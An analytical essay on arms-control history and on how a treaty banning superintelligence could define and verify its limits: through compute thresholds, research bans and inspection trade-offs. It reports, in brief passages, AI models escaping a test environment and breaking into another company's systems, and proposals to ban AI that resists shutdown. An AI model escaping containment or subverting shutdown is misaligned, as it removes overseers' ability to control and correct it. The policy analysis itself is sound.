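Australia could protect its shell because the shell already existed, but negotiators who want to ban a future weapon have to guess what it will look like. In 1863 Russia developed a bullet that exploded on hard surfaces, for blowing up ammunition, and by 1867 it had a version that also exploded inside people. The Russian government offered to give up such bullets if others did. In the St Petersburg Declaration of 1868, 19 states banned explosive or inflammable projectiles weighing less than 400 grams. The ban applied only to wars among those states, because Britain wanted to remain free to use the bullets in its colonial wars.

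Armies now regularly break the weight limit, at least technically, by using tracer bullets, small grenades and exploding anti-equipment ammunition that weigh less than 400 grams. But they have rarely used bullets meant to explode inside the body. Scharre and Lamberth advise negotiators to define a future weapon by its intended effect, as the blinding-laser protocol does, and to avoid technical details that may change. The German gas attack at Ypres supports this advice, since Germany got round a rule about projectiles by releasing the gas from canisters.

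Other governments, however, can't see intent. Britain said the guns on its merchant ships were defensive, but a submarine commander could not safely rely on that. The intention behind an exploding bullet is easier to judge because a bullet made to burst in flesh has few other uses, whereas a general technology such as AI has many. Scharre and Lamberth compare a promise of "no AI" to a promise of "no industrialisation" in the late nineteenth century, and see more hope in limits on particular military uses.

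Campaigners against a future weapon also lack victims whose injuries might shock the public. In 1899 the American delegate Alfred Thayer Mahan objected to the ban on gas shells because the shells did not exist yet, so nobody could prove they were cruel. Opponents of blinding lasers solved this problem by pointing to victims of an older weapon. In a 1994 pamphlet, the ICRC linked lasers to the soldiers blinded by gas in the First World War. The political scientist Richard Price calls this technique "grafting".

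A flawed early rule can give campaigners something to build on later. When Britain began making expanding bullets in the 1890s, it argued that the St Petersburg Declaration did not cover them because they did not explode. Critics replied that the bullets broke the spirit of the declaration. At The Hague in 1899, supporters of a new ban pointed out that its wording resembled language Britain had already accepted.

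The rules on bombing were much slower to have an influence. In the 1930s the League of Nations cited the 1923 draft when it condemned air raids on cities in Spain and China. In 1963 a Tokyo court treated the draft as customary law when it considered the atomic bombings. States did not agree on formal rules for air attacks on land targets until 1977.

Whether armies obey an early ban at first is therefore not the only test of its value. But nearly every weapons law has some predecessor, so almost any failed rule can later look useful. The bombing rules took more than fifty years to mature, and air raids killed hundreds of thousands of civilians in that time. Governments can learn from a failed rule only if they get another chance. They might not get one if the new weapon gave its first owner permanent dominance or escaped human control.

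The St Petersburg Declaration suggests that negotiators can act early if they state a ban's purpose plainly, because their successors can then replace technical terms that stop working. The Declaration's weight limit became obsolete, but later treaties adopted its principle that weapons should not uselessly increase the suffering of men already disabled.

### The talks on autonomous weapons

Governments are now trying to write rules for autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without anyone approving the strike. The person who activates such a weapon may not know exactly what it will hit, or when and where. This definition is based on what the weapon does, so it does not match familiar categories such as drones or AI weapons. Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) points out that some military drones leave every targeting decision to a human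 operator, and some autonomous weapons do not use AI.

Lena Trabucco of the University of Copenhagen, writing for the Hoover Institution, notes that states have no generally accepted definition of an autonomous weapon, although they had no such trouble defining expanding bullets or chemical agents. Autonomy is partly a matter of degree. A person may choose each target, approve a target the machine has chosen, or only switch it on, and an enemy may be unable to tell which.

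Observers disagree about whether armies have used fully autonomous lethal weapons. IBTimes UK's *US Plans To Resist Binding Killer Robot Rules* cites experts who see no evidence yet of their use. Activists quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (2026) say drones able to strike targets independently have already appeared in some conflict zones. Under a ban, governments could have the same argument about whether anyone had broken it.

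Watts (2016), in *Autonomous weapons*, applied his list of conditions to these weapons and found reasons to expect states both to accept and to resist limits on them. He concluded that states were unlikely to agree soon to an advance ban or to meaningful specific rules, and ten years later they have agreed to neither. He thought agreement was especially unlikely because nobody knew how effective the weapons would be.

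The CCW's 128 members have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade. They decide by consensus, so any member can block a proposal. Before their review conference in Geneva in November 2026, a group of government experts agreed on elements of a possible accord, but not on whether it should be legally binding. Seven countries, including Austria, Brazil and Mexico, proposed opening negotiations on binding rules. The United States, Russia and Israel opposed binding rules, and the United States suggested spending five years on voluntary guidelines instead. Russia also blocked the agenda on the opening day by demanding that observers speak only at the end of the session. No other state supported that demand, according to IBTimes UK.

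The conference ended on 21 November with a compromise that gives the experts two years to develop an accord and recommend whether it should be binding. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called this a "significant achievement", although the secretary-general had wanted a binding treaty by the end of 2026. The ICRC regretted the lack of a clear mandate to negotiate such a treaty, which 163 states had supported in a UN committee the month before, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026).

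The News International's *UN talks fail to ban AI 'Killer Robots'* (2026) reports that the Swiss diplomat who chaired the conference said the talks would help determine which autonomous weapons to ban and which to permit under regulation. In Schelling's terms this is closer to "some gas" than to "no gas", so a great deal depends on where the experts draw the line. The campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots wants to prohibit weapons that target people and weapons that humans can't meaningfully control, but a government could claim meaningful control over almost any weapon. A ban on weapons that target people would draw a more recognisable line, similar to the Mine Ban Treaty's distinction between mines set off by people and mines set off by vehicles. But an autonomous weapon's choice of targets may depend on software, which its owner can change far more easily than the trigger of a mine.

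The missing definition was probably not the main obstacle in Geneva, since the experts had already agreed on elements of an accord and the remaining dispute was about whether to be bound by one. A state that wants to avoid limits can also use an unsettled definition as a reason to wait. If the experts settle the definition by 2028 and the United States and Russia still refuse a binding protocol, it will probably be because they find the weapons too useful to give up.

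## Where could a ban on superintelligence draw its line?

Negotiators of a ban on superintelligence would have the same trouble with definitions as the experts in Geneva, and they would also be defining something that doesn't exist yet. They could prohibit AI above a certain level of ability, AI trained with more than a certain amount of computation, AI with dangerous properties such as resisting shutdown, or the research that might lead to superintelligence. Several published proposals combine these approaches.

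### Defining superintelligence by what it can do

The *Statement on Superintelligence* (2025), a one-sentence appeal published by the Future of Life Institute, calls for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence", to last until there is "strong public buy-in" and scientists broadly agree that developers can build such a system safely and control it. An accompanying note describes superintelligence as AI that can "significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks". The appeal makes no exception for armed forces. But a government's lawyers would want to know how large a lead is significant, which tasks "essentially all" leaves out, and who decides when scientists agree.

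Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky founded, define superintelligence by its danger. Their draft treaty, in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), covers any AI so far beyond humans that it could "plan and successfully execute the destruction of humanity".

Legislators have proposed national bans too. In September 2026, the Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced a bill in the British Parliament that the campaign group ControlAI had drafted. According to Mondaq's *Will The UK Change Its Course On AI Regulation?* (2026), it would ban AI that could seriously damage national security through its ability to "neutralise, displace, circumvent, subvert, or render ineffective relevant human authorities". Bills of this kind very rarely become law (Pinsent Masons, *Lawmakers seek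 ban on 'superintelligent' AI*). An American bill from the same month would make its ban permanent and create a cabinet-level department to police the industry (Barrett, *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*, 2026).

These definitions cover different systems. An AI that was brilliant at biology and hacking but poor at everything else might be able to destroy humanity without outperforming people at most tasks. A hacking program that could shut down British police and military networks might fall under Sobel's bill even though nobody would call it superintelligent.

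Officials would also struggle to test for any of these abilities. A model's score can depend on the software around it, such as a program that manages the information the model works from. Suppose a treaty banned any system that scored above 80 percent on a set of puzzles, and a model scored 60 percent with the examiners' software but 95 percent with its developer's. Whether the model was legal would depend on which software was used, so a government that wanted to keep it would have it tested with the examiners' software.

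If people can solve every puzzle in a test, even a perfect score shows only that a system has caught up with them. To show that it far exceeds them, examiners would need problems that no person can solve but whose answers they can check. Mathematics has such problems, since a computer can check a proof, but there is no comparable way to check a military plan. And nobody could safely test whether a system can destroy humanity.

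A test of ability may also come too late, after a government has built the system it promised not to build. Scher and colleagues would prefer to limit ability directly, but they concede that nobody can confidently predict a system's abilities before it is trained. Their draft treaty therefore presumes that anyone who develops AI without permission and beyond its other limits is trying to build superintelligence. In practice, the numerical limits determine who has broken the treaty, while the definition of superintelligence states its purpose.

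### Forbidding dangerous properties

Some campaigners would ban certain properties in any AI system, however capable it is overall. According to The News International's *2026 Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), the declaration's supporters do not want companies to build systems that copy themselves, control autonomous weapons or resist being switched off. The American bill would have the new department supervise the removal of abilities such as "subverting shutdown commands", according to the Office of Senator Bernie Sanders' *Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act Release Summary*.

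A ban could also forbid combinations of properties. Persuasion's *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence* describes superintelligence as vastly more capable than humans, fully autonomous, and able to overpower a country's security institutions. A rule against combining autonomy with generality would allow a chess program, which is autonomous but narrow, and a chatbot that only answers questions, which is general but leaves people to act on its answers. It would prohibit a system that could pursue almost any goal by itself.

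But autonomy often comes from the software around a model. A programmer can turn a chatbot into an agent by writing a short program that feeds its answers back to it and lets it operate other software. An army could add or remove a requirement for human approval just as easily, so an inspector who found the requirement in place would have little assurance that it would still be there the next day. The rule would also cover general-purpose agents that companies already sell for writing software.

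A ban that covered only AI that acts on its own would not cover a superintelligence that only gave advice, which could still help one state dominate the others. This line therefore suits a government that fears losing control of AI better than one that fears domination by a rival.

Developers may also be unable to comply. According to Mondaq, OpenAI disclosed in July 2026 that its models had escaped a test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models. A developer that cannot reliably contain a model during testing cannot promise that none of its models will ever evade control. Similarly, submarine commanders in the First World War had clear orders that were hard to follow safely.

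### Limiting the computation used in training

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, counted in floating-point operations, or FLOP. Developers can estimate it before a run begins, so a limit can apply before anyone has built a dangerous system. Inspectors can also count the chips and measure the electricity that training requires. The draft by Scher and colleagues has three thresholds.

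| Size of training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10^22 FLOP | No approval or monitoring |
| From 10^22 to 10^24 FLOP, or to 10^23 for further training of a finished model | Advance report, approved techniques only, and written approval from both American and Chinese inspectors |
| Above those limits | Prohibited |

MIRI's *Summary* (2026), published in May, describes a current draft with the same thresholds. Scher and colleagues set the main limit slightly below the training compute of models near the state of the art in August 2025. Training the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3, for example, took about 3 × 10^24 FLOP. By the middle of that year, between 50 and 100 models had passed 10^24. Under the draft, their owners could keep running them but could use no more than 10^23 FLOP to train them further.

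The rules would bind governments as well as companies. If the Chinese army wanted to train a model with 10^23 FLOP, it would have to show its code and data to the treaty's technical staff and get the consent of an American inspector at the site, just as the Pentagon would need a Chinese inspector's consent. The technical body could allow exceptions, even above 10^24 FLOP. The draft gives safety tests, self-driving vehicles and medical technology as examples, and doesn't mention weapons or intelligence work. Exceptions could also cover any other activity that the body's director considers safe.

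The draft's one concession to armed forces and intelligence agencies is that sensitive computing centres could have more automated checks and fewer visits by foreigners. The same limits on training would apply there. Scher and colleagues admit that treating sites differently could weaken the agreement if governments thought it unfair.

A compute limit covers large models that do something harmless, which is why the draft needs exceptions. It also misses small models with a dangerous speciality, and it may miss a large project that a state divides among several companies or countries. Daley asks how a treaty should add up the parts of such a project.

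### Why the limit drifts

Developers keep finding ways to get the same ability from fewer operations, so a fixed limit becomes looser every year. Scher and colleagues cite a historical trend in which the training compute needed for a given ability falls by a factor of three each year. If a model needs 10^26 FLOP today, then after four years an equally capable one would need

10^26 / 3^4 ≈ 1.2 × 10^24 FLOP.

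If efficiency improved sixfold each year, the figure would be 10^26 / 6^4, or about 7.7 × 10^22.

The draft also lets people own up to 16 H100s, a type of Nvidia AI chip, or their equivalent without monitoring. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025 and would take about a week to perform 10^22 operations, two years to perform 10^24 and 200 years to perform 10^26. The table shows how soon these long computing times would stop offering protection. Its first row uses an invented, slower rate of progress to show what might happen if a ban on research slowed progress.

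| Yearly gain in efficiency | FLOP needed after four years | Time on 16 H100s | Years until the run needs less than 10^24 | Years until it needs less than 10^22 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5× | 2.0 × 10^25 | 40 years | 11.4 | 22.7 |
| 3× | 1.2 × 10^24 | 2.5 years | 4.2 | 8.4 |
| 6× | 7.7 × 10^22 | 8 weeks | 2.6 | 5.1 |

At the sixfold rate, a state could secretly repeat today's 10^26 run four years from now on a rack of chips that the treaty does not monitor. The technical body could lower the limits in response, but to keep pace with even the threefold rate over those four years, it would have to cut the permitted 16 H100s to about a fifth of one. That is roughly the capacity of a home computer, since MIRI's summary puts an H100 at three to ten times the capacity of most home computers. Scher and colleagues doubt that anyone could monitor machines that common, and think it would be wrong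 to try.

The draft's procedure for lowering limits also makes drift more likely. The director can change a threshold for 30 days in an emergency, but after that the change needs the agreement of both the United States and China. Either government can therefore keep a loose limit that benefits it by refusing to agree. Thresholds can also easily go unchanged from one proposal to the next. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) proposed a moratorium above a threshold that would start at 10^24 FLOP, and MIRI was using the same figure two and a half years later. If efficiency tripled each year, 10^24 operations would have achieved about 15 times as much by then.

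The true rate is open to dispute. The threefold figure is an average over past years, and a single invention can exceed it. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's chatbots, cut the computation needed by a factor of 7.2 on its own. The average also comes from years when researchers were free to publish and compete, so it may overstate progress under a ban, or understate it if AI systems take over more of the research. Daley expects domestic opponents of any agreement to exploit this kind of uncertainty, much as opponents of a nuclear test ban stressed the most pessimistic assumptions about hidden explosions. Opponents could assume the sixfold rate and call the limit worthless, supporters could assume the threefold rate and call it adequate, and neither side could prove the other wrong in advance.

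### More ability without more training

A model can also become more capable after training if its owner uses more computation each time it runs. It can reason for longer before answering, or make many attempts and keep the best. Suppose it solves a hard problem in 2 percent of attempts. If it makes 100 independent attempts and a program can recognise the right answer, its chance of success is 1 − 0.98^100, or about 87 percent. Repeated attempts help less in planning a war, where no program can pick out the best plan.

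None of this changes the model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, so it doesn't count as training under MIRI's draft. Daley points out that reasoning models can gain new abilities this way without a new training run. He therefore sees training compute as a useful warning sign that a treaty can monitor for now, but not as a permanent measure of ability.

A treaty could also limit how governments run their models, but that would require much more intrusive checks. Inspectors may be able to distinguish training from ordinary use without knowing what the army is asking its model, but they would need to know much more to make sure the model isn't helping to design its successor. In August 2025, Scher and colleagues thought existing models weren't obviously good enough to contribute much to superintelligence this way. They warned that monitoring would become harder, or perhaps impossible,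 if governments waited while models improved.

### Banning the research

Since better methods erode a compute limit, Scher and colleagues would also restrict the search for them. Their draft covers four kinds of work:

- training methods that would make general-purpose AI much more capable or much cheaper to train;
- methods for training across scattered sites, or for evading the compute limits;
- better ways of manufacturing AI chips;
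- designs for faster or more efficient AI chips.

The technical body would decide which of this work to prohibit and which to monitor. Governments could not fund, teach or publish the prohibited work, and their armies could not do it in secret.

A research ban acts earliest of the four lines, and it is the only one that directly slows the drift of a compute limit. It also restricts ordinary science the most. The draft encourages work on particular applications, such as drug discovery, provided it doesn't advance general abilities, but researchers often can't tell in advance whether it will. Google researchers introduced the transformer in 2017 in a paper mainly about machine translation, and it became the basis of general-purpose AI. To block that paper, a rule would have had to restrict translation research, and much useful work would have been lost with it.

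Governments have restricted ideas before. Scher and colleagues cite the American Atomic Energy Act of 1946, which made information about nuclear weapons secret by default, even when private citizens discovered it. But the United States was protecting its own lead. Under a ban on superintelligence, a government would have to stop its own scientists from making discoveries that might help it, while unsure whether a few people in a rival's laboratory were still working on them.

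| Line | When it acts | What it wrongly catches | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ability | After training | Narrow hacking tools, under Sobel's definition | Systems that do badly in the chosen test |
| Forbidden properties | In design and testing | Ordinary software agents | A superintelligence that only advises |
| Training compute | Before training | Large but harmless models | Efficient or specialised models, and gains made after training |
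| Research | Before anyone can plan the training run | Useful work on narrower AI | Secret or accidental discoveries |

### Is "no superintelligence" as clear as "no gas"?

Scharre and Lamberth argue that "no AI" is less clear than "no gas" because people disagree about what counts as AI. A ban on superintelligence avoids much of this difficulty, because a system that outperforms every general and scientist is easy to distinguish from a program that predicts when a truck will break down.

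A promise not to build superintelligence is less clear near the limit. Soldiers could recognise gas, and an army either released it or did not. But AI improves by degrees, and no obvious gap separates a very good general model from a superintelligence. Rivals would be competing in the range where the term is vague, and each could claim that its newest system was still permitted. The objection to "no AI" therefore also applies to "no superintelligence", though it affects a much smaller part of what armies do.

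Supporters of a ban can reply that negotiators could set a low, simple limit, such as "no training above 10^24 FLOP", without locating the exact threshold of superintelligence, and accept that it also bans many harmless models. Officials would then count operations instead of judging intelligence. But 10^24 is a weaker focal point than "no gas". Zero stands out from every other amount of gas, while 10^23 and 10^25 are just as round as 10^24, so rivals would be unlikely to settle on the same number without talking.

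A written treaty can make up for the lack of a natural line. Scher and colleagues cite the Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974, in which the United States and the Soviet Union limited underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons. That number was as arbitrary as a limit of 10^24 operations would be. But the force of a 150-kiloton explosion stayed the same, while 10^24 operations can produce increasingly capable AI. The St Petersburg Declaration's 400-gram limit ended up covering harmless ammunition, whereas a fixed compute limit would end up allowing dangerous AI.

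"No new general-purpose models" would be a more natural line, closer to "no gas", but it would bring back the problem of deciding which models are general. It would also require governments to give up more.

### What a low limit would cost

Under MIRI's limits, hospitals, companies and armies could keep using the general models they already had, with modest additional training, but could not train much larger ones. A hospital group that wanted a large new diagnostic model would have to apply for an exception, as would an army that wanted one to analyse satellite images. The army would also have to let its main rival's inspector judge its request. Each exception would make the limit less burdensome but also less simple, closer to a rule of "some gas" than "no gas".

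A higher limit would leave more room for civilian and military AI but would protect for less time. Raising the limit tenfold gives up about two years of protection if efficiency improves threefold each year, and about 15 months at the sixfold rate. Nobody knows how much training a superintelligence would need, so negotiators could not say how many years of protection they could safely give up.

How much states give up also depends on when the ban begins, because every model finished before then stays in use. Governments that signed after another few years of progress would keep much better models for their armies and might find the ban easier to accept. But the permitted models would then be closer to superintelligence, so a state that broke the agreement would have less work left to reach it.

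## When can rivals verify a limit without exposing their secrets?

Verification means judging from inspections, declarations or intelligence whether another state is complying with an agreement. An army that needs its main rival's inspector to approve a project must let him into its buildings, where he may learn much more than whether it is keeping its promise. Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* that closer inspection can make agreement impossible, even though it makes cheating harder.

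The two political scientists ask why rivals rarely avoid an arms race by agreeing at the start on the settlement it would have produced anyway. Such a deal could save them much of their military spending. In 2016 the world spent about $2.7 trillion on its armed forces, or 2.2 percent of its output. Fear of secret cheating doesn't fully explain why these deals are rare, because a state can prove it isn't cheating by letting its rival look everywhere. But that access may also show the rival how to win a war, a problem called the transparency-security trade-off.

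### Detection and disclosure

The model has two states, A and B. B might arm, and A wants to prevent that. In each period, A either acts against B (by war, sanctions or an arms build-up of its own) or offers B a share of what they are disputing. B decides whether to open itself to monitoring and whether to accept the offer. If B refuses the offer, conflict follows.

If B accepts, it can still try to arm in secret. Each attempt uses resources and may fail, leaving B to try again later. If an attempt succeeds, B reveals it at once to use its new strength in bargaining. A may detect a failed attempt through spies and satellites, and inspections make detection more likely. A never gets a false alarm, unlike the governments in 1940 that had to interpret stray bombs.

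Without a deal, B stays closed to monitoring and tries to arm. In the online appendix to *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman point out that B stays closed to keep A from learning anything it could use in a conflict. B isn't hiding its intentions, since A expects it to arm anyway.

In a deal without inspections, B promises not to arm and A rewards it with a better share. If A catches B cheating, the reward stops. In simplified notation, such a deal is possible only if

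δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]*S* ≥ δλ(*N* − *b*) − *k*.

The right side is what B expects to gain from one secret attempt to arm. The left side is the most that A can take away, multiplied by the chance that A will have reason to do so, either because the attempt succeeds or because it fails and A detects it. The table defines the symbols and gives values for an invented example.

| Symbol | Meaning | Example |
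|---|---|---|
| δ | Weight given to each period relative to the one before | 0.95 |
| 1/(1 − δ) | Total value of the dispute over all periods | 20 |
| *k* | B's cost of one attempt to arm | 0.1 |
| λ | Chance that one attempt succeeds | 0.10 or 0.15 |
| τ | Chance that A detects a failed attempt | To be found |
| *N* | What B can expect in total once it is armed | 14 |
| *a*, *b* | What A and B can expect without a deal | 11 and 8 |
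| *S* | Surplus from a deal, 1/(1 − δ) − *a* − *b* | 1 |
| *a*′, *b*′ | What A and B can expect from a conflict that starts while B is open to inspection | To be found |

A deal with inspections has to meet two conditions. The first is the same inequality, but with the higher τ that inspections provide. If inspections have made a conflict worth more to A than having no deal, *a*′ and *b*′ also replace *a* and *b*, including in the surplus. The second condition is

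1 + δ*a*′ + δ[λ*N* + (1 − λ)*b*] − *k* ≤ 1/(1 − δ).

Each state may be tempted to break the deal. A could use what its inspectors have learned to attack in the next period, which would give it *a*′. B could expel the inspectors and then try to arm, which accounts for the terms in *N*, *b* and *k*. The 1 is the value of the current period, which the two states have already divided. If the left side exceeds the total value of the dispute, no division can satisfy both states. The inspections must therefore detect enough to deter B without disclosing so much that A would rather attack.

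### What faster arming does to a deal

With the values in the table, conflict would break out at once if there were no deal, and the surplus of 1 is what the conflict would destroy. Suppose each attempt to arm has a 10 percent chance of success. The first inequality then becomes

0.95(0.1 + 0.9τ) ≥ 0.47,

so A has to detect at least 44 percent of failed attempts. If the chance of success is 15 percent, A has to detect 76 percent of them.

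Faster arming also reduces what inspectors can safely learn. If arming has a 10 percent chance of success, inspections can raise a conflict's value to A by about 0.5 before the deal breaks down. At 15 percent, they can raise it by only 0.2, because B has more to gain by expelling the inspectors and arming.

The next table compares four ways of monitoring B. It assumes that B loses in a conflict whatever A gains from the inspections.

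| Monitoring | Chance of detection | A's gain in a conflict | Result if λ = 0.10 | Result if λ = 0.15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spying only | 0.30 | 0 | No deal, B would cheat | No deal, B would cheat |
| A few inspections | 0.60 | 0.1 | Deal | No deal, B would cheat |
| Inspections anywhere | 0.85 | 0.3 | Deal | No deal, A would learn too much |
| A sensor that detects only the banned weapon | 0.85 | 0.1 | Deal | Deal |

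When B can arm quickly, a few inspections are not enough to detect it, but allowing inspections anywhere exposes too many secrets. The sensor works because it improves detection while revealing little else.

If B had a 20 percent chance of success, A would have to detect about 112 percent of its failed attempts, so no monitoring could save the deal. Coe and Vaynman avoid this case by assuming that periods are short, which gives B little chance of arming before A can react. On that assumption, they prove that if inspections revealed nothing of military use, some deal would always be possible, however tempting it was to cheat. The assumption fits battleships better than a weapon that a state could finish before others could respond.

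The severity of the trade-off depends partly on the weapon. Inspectors can check a ban on producing nuclear explosive material by visiting a few large plants. If states could make the material freely but not put it into bombs, inspectors might need access to many military bases, because that work is small-scale, quick and easy to disguise as testing of ordinary explosives. The trade-off also depends on the country, since a state with a free press and privately owned factories has fewer secrets to lose than one whose army owns the factories and protects the regime.

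Coe and Vaynman's model also implies that a complete ban requires the closest inspection, even though it may be the clearest limit. A state skilled in nuclear technology needs less monitoring under a limit of a hundred warheads than under a limit of zero, because a few hidden warheads matter much more when nobody else is supposed to have any.

### Iraq and the inspectors

After the Gulf War of 1991, the United States wanted proof that Iraq had given up its nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, but spying alone could not support a deal. Iraq had come close to building a nuclear bomb before the war, and it kept the scientists who could restart its programmes. American intelligence had missed much of Iraq's weapons work, and investigators learned of some hidden elements only after Saddam Hussein's son-in-law defected over a family quarrel.

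Inspectors therefore needed access to almost everything, including Saddam's palaces, which were large enough to hide weapons work. But the United States was helping Iraqis trying to overthrow him, and a palace inspection could reveal how his guards protected him. The Special Security Office was responsible for both hiding the weapons programmes and keeping Saddam safe. The CIA had infiltrated earlier inspection teams and reportedly used their visits to coordinate with people plotting a coup.

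The political scientist Gregory Koblentz, on whose work Coe and Vaynman rely, found that nearly all of Iraq's obstruction of inspectors occurred at sites connected with Saddam's security. In recordings captured after the 2003 invasion, Iraqi officials discuss whether the latest inspection request would endanger the regime. Iraq had no weapons to hide and had suspended its programmes by 1996, although it planned to resume them once sanctions ended. Many American officials nevertheless took its refusals as evidence that it was hiding weapons.

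Coe and Vaynman conclude that without the trade-off Iraq would have had no reason to refuse inspections, and the two countries would have avoided the 2003 war. The evidence about the palaces is strong, but it doesn't fully support this conclusion, because a government that was already trying to remove Saddam might not have left him alone even after full inspections. The Iraqi case does show that it matters who is inspecting and what else they want, since the same palace visit would have been much less dangerous if no foreign power had been organising a coup.

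### Warships and aircraft between the wars

The naval treaties of 1922 and 1930 had no inspectors. Navies built battleships in the open, so spies and newspapers could report on them. The British Admiralty thought inspection unnecessary for counting ships or measuring their guns. Spies could miss a small excess in a ship's tonnage, but the Admiralty expected to notice a large one.

Governments also discussed limits on armies and air forces but agreed on none. Conscription let a country expand its army quickly, and factories that built civil aircraft could switch to bombers. Only inspectors could have told what a factory was really for. France insisted on inspections, but Britain resisted them.

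Britain was afraid that inspectors would discover how little war material it had. Some of its stocks had fallen dangerously low, and the Admiralty thought this was acceptable only as long as other countries didn't know. One minister spoke of the "bareness of the cupboard". Britain had promised to help defend France against Germany, and the French would have doubted the promise if they had seen the stocks. American officials worried similarly about what Japan might learn of the defences of the Philippines.

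The Allies had shown that inspection was possible in practice by imposing it on Germany after 1918. Coe and Vaynman cite British and French officials who believed it had worked. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe 2023), drawing on the work of the historian Richard Shuster, describes more difficulty. Many of Germany's 7,000 factories could make both civilian and military goods, and one firm produced artillery while pretending to make railway equipment. Inspectors had to return repeatedly and without warning. Germany put up with this because it had lost the war, and no undefeated power would have accepted it so readily.

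One alternative explanation is that governments were trying to limit offensive weapons and considered battleships more offensive than armies. Coe and Vaynman found little sign of this in the conference records. Each country tended to describe the weapons it relied on most as defensive.

Coe and Vaynman mention another limit that spies might have been able to check. The powers could have banned the manufacture of all motor vehicles, civilian as well as military, so that nobody had to work out whether a lorry was meant for military use. This would have greatly slowed the creation of mechanised armies, but it would also have badly hurt the civilian economy. A broad ban can be easier to verify than a narrow one, provided governments are willing to give up the civilian uses too.

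### Counting missile silos from space

American and Soviet officials recognised the trade-off from the beginning of the Cold War. A CIA report in 1951 said that thorough inspections would make it harder for the Soviet Union to conceal weapons but would also expose more American secrets. The Soviet Union made a similar point at the United Nations in 1959. That year it accepted inspections in Antarctica, where they didn't threaten its military secrets, so it evidently didn't object to inspections on principle.

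In 1964 the United States proposed that it and the Soviet Union freeze their missiles, bombers and missile defences at existing levels, with extensive inspections. The Soviet Union refused. A senior American official later said the inspections had been no more acceptable to the Americans, who worried about revealing details of their warheads. The United States sometimes proposed inspections it didn't want because it was confident the Soviet Union would reject them. A government's public negotiating position is therefore an unreliable guide to what it would have accepted.

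Eight years later the two countries signed SALT I without inspections. By then, American satellites could reliably count missile silos and submarines, though not the missiles inside them, so the negotiators limited launchers. Diplomats use the term "national technical means" for satellites and other tools that a state uses without the other side's help. In Coe and Vaynman's account, these tools made the agreement possible and determined what it limited.

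Vaynman and Volpe emphasise that Soviet nuclear missiles became easier to distinguish from space rockets. In the early 1960s the Soviet Union used the same boosters and launch sites for both, so satellite photographs could not show the difference. By the early 1970s the nuclear missiles were in underground silos, while space rockets had become larger and launched from well-known sites. American intelligence analysts had little trouble telling them apart in a 1971 estimate.

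Both changes probably helped, but the military balance had also shifted. The 1964 freeze would have left the Soviet Union with fewer weapons than the United States, and by 1972 the two were much closer to parity. Moscow might have rejected the freeze even if satellites could have verified it perfectly. The comparison therefore shows that better monitoring was useful, but not that it decided the outcome.

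### A sensor at the factory gate

Satellites were less useful for monitoring the medium-range missiles that the INF Treaty later abolished, because these missiles were small and their launchers could move at night. In the first round of talks, from 1980 to 1983, the United States demanded inspections "anytime, anywhere". The Soviet Union refused because it believed the inspectors would study its other weapons.

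American officials then began to consider what Soviet inspectors might see in the United States, such as stealth technology, radar and industrial processes. Critics in the government called the demand the "Fruit Loops" proposal, because it would have let Soviet inspectors visit even a breakfast cereal factory. The CIA recommended doing without on-site inspections altogether.

The hardest problem was a Soviet factory that made both the banned SS-20 and the SS-25, a longer-range missile that remained legal. The two had identical first stages but second stages of different sizes. American engineers designed an X-ray scanner for the factory gate that measured the second stage through the missile's closed container. It could show whether a departing missile was an SS-20 but revealed little else about the SS-25. Both sides also agreed to limit continuous monitoring to one factory in each country.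 The Americans accepted the risk that the Soviet Union might still be able to hide some violations.

Soviet leaders had also changed their minds. At a Politburo meeting in August 1986, the head of the general staff, Sergei Akhromeev, objected that inspectors in Europe would see how weak and disorganised Soviet divisions were. The political leaders outvoted him. They had come to think the army was mainly trying to hide its incompetence, which would be embarrassing to reveal but wouldn't change the balance of power. By April 1987 Mikhail Gorbachev was proposing more intrusive inspections than the United States wanted.

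This case fits Coe and Vaynman's argument closely, because the negotiators settled the limits first and kept arguing about verification until the last weeks. But it also shows how hard it is to measure the trade-off separately from politics. Soviet military secrets hadn't become much less sensitive between 1983 and 1987, but the country had a new leader who judged the danger differently, so the inspections may have seemed safe because political attitudes had changed. The scanner is better evidence for the model because it changed what inspectors could learn, regardless of what either leader thought of the other.

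Negotiators can also soften the trade-off by having a neutral body inspect and report only whether a state is complying, though spies may infiltrate such a body, as happened in Iraq. Another option is to leave the most sensitive places out of the deal. The nuclear agreement with Iran provided for close monitoring of reactors and centrifuge plants but not of the military bases where Iran had reportedly tested explosives for a bomb. Coe and Vaynman suggest that Iran might have refused a deal covering the bases, because inspections could have shown the United States what to bomb.

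They also report that the arms races in their cases account for almost 40 percent of the world's inflation-adjusted military spending over the past two centuries. They therefore tested their argument on some of the largest arms races in history, but the figure doesn't measure how much of the spending the trade-off caused. The United States and the Soviet Union would have maintained large forces even under a perfectly verified treaty, and they spent some of their money on competition that neither side was trying to limit. To estimate the cost of the trade-off, one would have to know which agreements they would have reached without it and how much those agreements would have saved.

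### Twenty-four technologies

Coe and Vaynman chose a few important cases. Vaynman and Tristan Volpe later tried to cover every technology that states have used as a weapon or weapon platform since the industrial revolution. They identified 24, from artillery to cyber weapons, and divided some into periods because the technology had changed, which gave them 29 episodes.

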